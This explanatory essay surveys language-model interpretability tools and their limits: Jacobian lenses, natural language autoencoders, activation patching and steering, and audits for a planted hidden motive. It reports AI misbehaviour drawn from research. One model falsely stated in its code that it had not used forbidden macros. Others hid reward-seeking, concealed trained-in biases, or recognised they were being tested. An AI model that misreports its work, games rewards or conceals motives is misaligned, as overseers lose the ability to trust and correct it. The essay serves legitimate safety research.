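*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words. A Jacobian is a table of rates. Here it records how much each number in the model's final layer would change if a number in an earlier layer rose slightly. The researchers average this table over a thousand prompts, over positions in each text, and over the effects on all later positions. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens then calculates

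word scores = W × J × activations,

where J is the averaged table and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word.

In a small example with two activations, J and W can be combined into one table. Suppose raising the first activation by 1 adds 0.6 to the score of "halfway" and 0.1 to the score of "done", while raising the second by 1 subtracts 0.2 from "halfway" and adds 0.3 to "done". With activations of 2 and −1, "halfway" scores 1.4 and "done" scores −0.1, so "halfway" ranks first.

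An activation's effect in one text may be peculiar to that text, so averaging over many texts picks out the words that the activation tends to make more likely in general. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, while the lens showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", although the model's output did not always mention suspicion.

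The lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to a few positions in the text with erratic gradients, which distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. The new lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

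A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives a set of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises

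average of (original activations − reconstructed activations)².

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a smaller error earns a higher reward.

This formula does not require the description to be readable, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The team therefore begins by training both copies on summaries written by another model. At that stage the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, where always guessing the average would explain 0%. The finished versions explain 60 to 80%. To check for a private code between the two copies, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the points in them. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be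 in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, some claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Longer training didn't reduce the share of false claims. Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but the claims they care about, those about the model's reasoning, are much harder to check.

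These descriptions have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the cause was faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is convincing because the data confirmed a guess that started from activations.

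In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers also used a separate method, which traces the influence of sparse-autoencoder features on an output, and found that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's did.

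For evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these rates for Opus 4.6:

| Situation | Descriptions refer to a test |
|---|---|
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
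| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never mentioned a test in its output, so counting such mentions, as testers did before, would have given 0%.

Nobody can observe the true rate, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they altered the activations to strengthen the idea of being tested, and fell when they weakened that idea. When they reworded tests to seem more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven cases, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. But in a test involving blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long response. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two tests, but the 26% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share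 of problems on which the model recognised the benchmark.

The verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each token it explains. The researchers therefore consider it impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe needs only a few multiplications and additions per activation, so it could run all the time.

### Changing the activations

Measuring a model's activations can't establish that the model uses the information found there, so researchers also change the activations and watch the output. In ablation, they remove a neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. In patching, they replace an activation with its value from another run. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations.

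Cammarata's essay on readable neurons includes an ablation experiment on Qwen3-32B. The intact model correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". With 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied smaller models with a similar question: who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*? The model has to identify Simba before it can get to Scar. In a separate run, Yavuz asked only who the main character is, so that the right answer was Simba. He then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the separate run into the original one, at the last token of the question, and measured

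margin = score for Scar − score for Simba.

If Scar starts with a score of 20 and Simba with 15, the margin of 5 makes Scar about e⁵, or 148, times as probable as Simba. Across all the questions and models in the study, patching typically lowered the score of the right answer by 3.7 and raised the score of the other by 4.1. Changes of that size would give Scar 16.3 and Simba 19.1. The margin would then be −2.8, making Simba about 16 times as probable as Scar.

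Patching the selected neurons reversed the preference in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. We can conclude that the selected neurons' activations affect the answer to this question, and that disturbing 12 arbitrary neurons would not have the same effect.

To test whether these neurons store the idea of Simba, Yavuz this time replaced their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question. The margin still fell by 85 to 92%, depending on the model. In the example, it would fall from 5 to between 0.4 and 0.75. More than half of the original drop of 7.8 therefore requires no information about Simba, only the loss of whatever the neurons were contributing before.

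An earlier experiment in the same study shows how ablation can mislead. A small model had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so it looked as if the 12 contained knowledge of capitals. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries changed nothing, because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model needed that constant signal to answer well, but the signal contained nothing specific to any one country. The usual control, a comparison with random neurons, would not have revealed this alone.

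Steering can test a more specific explanation. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a natural language autoencoder's description of its activations suggested that they already represented "rabbit" as a word for the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines made little sense.

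That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made the word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a line in the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, and it gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction worked less well. Since the edit contained no request for odd numbers, the model's representation of the reward probably affects which number it gives. However, the original behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

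Not every feature people can interpret is useful for steering. A post in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it is useful for steering.

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Researchers can use these methods to check for this by suppressing the recognition and running the test again. In the Jacobian lens study, the model showed some new malicious behaviour after researchers removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional". But the removal also puts the model into a state that it would never reach by itself, so the disturbance might cause some of the bad behaviour. Removing random directions of the same size is a reasonable check, but the experiment with capitals showed that it may not be enough.

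### Many explanations that fit

When an experiment shows that a group of neurons produces a behaviour, another group might produce it too, and the first group might fit several incompatible descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations.

The task was to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to do this. One is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 if only the first is true. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 if either is true.

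| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods produce identical outputs, so test patterns can't show which one a network uses, but looking at the intermediate steps should.

Experiments on a single network can support many different explanations of how it works. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly with everything else removed. Each could be read as a set of logical steps in 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate methods for doing the task and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. A match counted only if swapping activations between runs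 always changed the output as expected under that method. Both methods had perfect matches, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

Some of these explanations may differ only trivially. The team didn't require circuits to be as small as possible, so two of the 85 might differ only by a neuron that does nothing useful. But they report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. A language model has to use its neurons for a huge number of tasks, which might leave fewer possible explanations for each. The multi-task result gives some support for this, though the number of explanations stopped falling at about four tasks.

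Yavuz looked for alternatives in real language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. He tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, including the empty one. For the question about Scar, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where all twelve neurons together reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

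This happened mostly when the model was already unsure of its answer, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 5, any six of them reverse the preference, so the 12 can be split into two groups that both work. If it starts at 7, eight are needed, and any two groups of eight must share at least four neurons. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on the question and on the size of effect the researcher requires.

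But the groups weren't arbitrary, since they had nearly the same effects when Yavuz reworded the question and far weaker effects on unrelated questions. We can conclude that these neurons can change the answer, but we would need more evidence to conclude that they are how the model gets the answer.

### When analysts choose different settings

A researcher looking for a circuit has to make many choices, such as how to rank connections, what to put in place of the parts left out, and how to score the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by testing 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 Small, using only options from published software. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

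About half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the criteria. For each of the others, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Mahale was thinking of the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which must describe a system's general logic. If two competent analysts would file contradictory statements about the same model, an inspector can't rely on either.

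He measured disagreement by the share of pairs of analysts whose statements differ. For example, if five of ten analysts name the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle ones, 31 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 69%. In the experiment, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. Analysts most often attributed the behaviour to early layers (41% of statements), followed by late layers (28%).

The circuits themselves hardly overlapped. A typical pair shared 4% of their combined connections, or about 15 connections if each circuit has 200.

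Standardising the scoring method, the most influential setting, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement, so a regulator could not secure agreement by mandating that setting alone. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they included, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search does better than chance, but its results are not consistent enough to base a legal document on.

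The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the circuits that survived came from a single scoring method. It still gives good reason to distrust a circuit found with only one set of choices. A better test is whether the circuit predicts something new. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. Méloux and colleagues also consider this pragmatic standard, under which an explanation must predict or control the model's behaviour but need not be the only one that can.

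### Searching for a planted motive

The most direct test of whether internal tools help is to hide a flaw in a model and ask somebody to find it. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

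An auditor, in this case an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. Noticing chocolate in a recipe wasn't enough. It had to establish that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic gives these results for auditors who could not see the training data:

| Auditor's tools | Audits that found the motive |
|---|---|
| Including a natural language autoencoder | 12–15% |
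| Without one, even with other internal tools | Under 3% |

In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, although they should have had an advantage over probes on this kind of task because nobody told the auditor what to look for. They had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive linking those habits.

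Auditors who could search the documents from the first stage of training often looked for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. After that, the natural language autoencoder added nothing. A real model's training data may not contain such a document.

A 12% success rate is useful if the auditor can try again. Ten independent audits would have about a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with at most 26% at a 3% rate. But repeated audits of the same model probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Someone auditing a real model would also have to decide which of ten different reports was right.

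An audit that finds nothing, however, provides little reassurance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the audit would detect such a motive 12% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance only falls to about 9%.

The planted motive may also have been unusually easy to put into words, because the model had learned it from documents that described it. The Jacobian lens displayed "reward" and "bias" in a model with a similar motive, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might not be able to describe some flaws, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, even where other methods can detect it. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network described individual biases but never mentioned reward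 models.

### Two aims for the field

Results like these have changed some researchers' goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) said his team at Google DeepMind was giving up on fully reverse-engineering models. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result in today's models. His example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

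The change responds to a real weakness, since an explanation of a circuit can be elegant and causally tested and still be one of thousands that fit. An audit has a clearer result, because it either finds the planted motive or doesn't. A clear task also makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about whether a complicated tool is better than a simple one, as the comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes showed. One commenter on the team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, raises a different worry about research that only follows curiosity, saying that the same curiosity drove much of the progress in AI that safety researchers are trying to make safe.

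Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to examine Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading the grader, which none of the model's written output mentioned. A developer can act on this kind of finding without understanding the rest of the network.

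*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing to pursue full understanding. In 2022, researchers traced how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Each head had 64 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the neurons. Training models with very few connections, a newer method, produces circuits that are orders of magnitude simpler. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because it makes the models easier to read before anyone analyses them. But in four years the field still went from that complicated circuit to ones that can be described in a paragraph, which is a reason not to treat the failures of 2025 as permanent.

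The pragmatic approach also depends on researchers choosing the right tasks. They can measure how well a tool finds a hidden motive because they know how to plant one, and they can look for signs of evaluation awareness because they already suspect it. But they can't build a task around a kind of failure nobody has imagined. A full account of a network would let them look for such a failure without first guessing what it was, which is much closer to what Matthias thought people lost when they stopped writing down rules.
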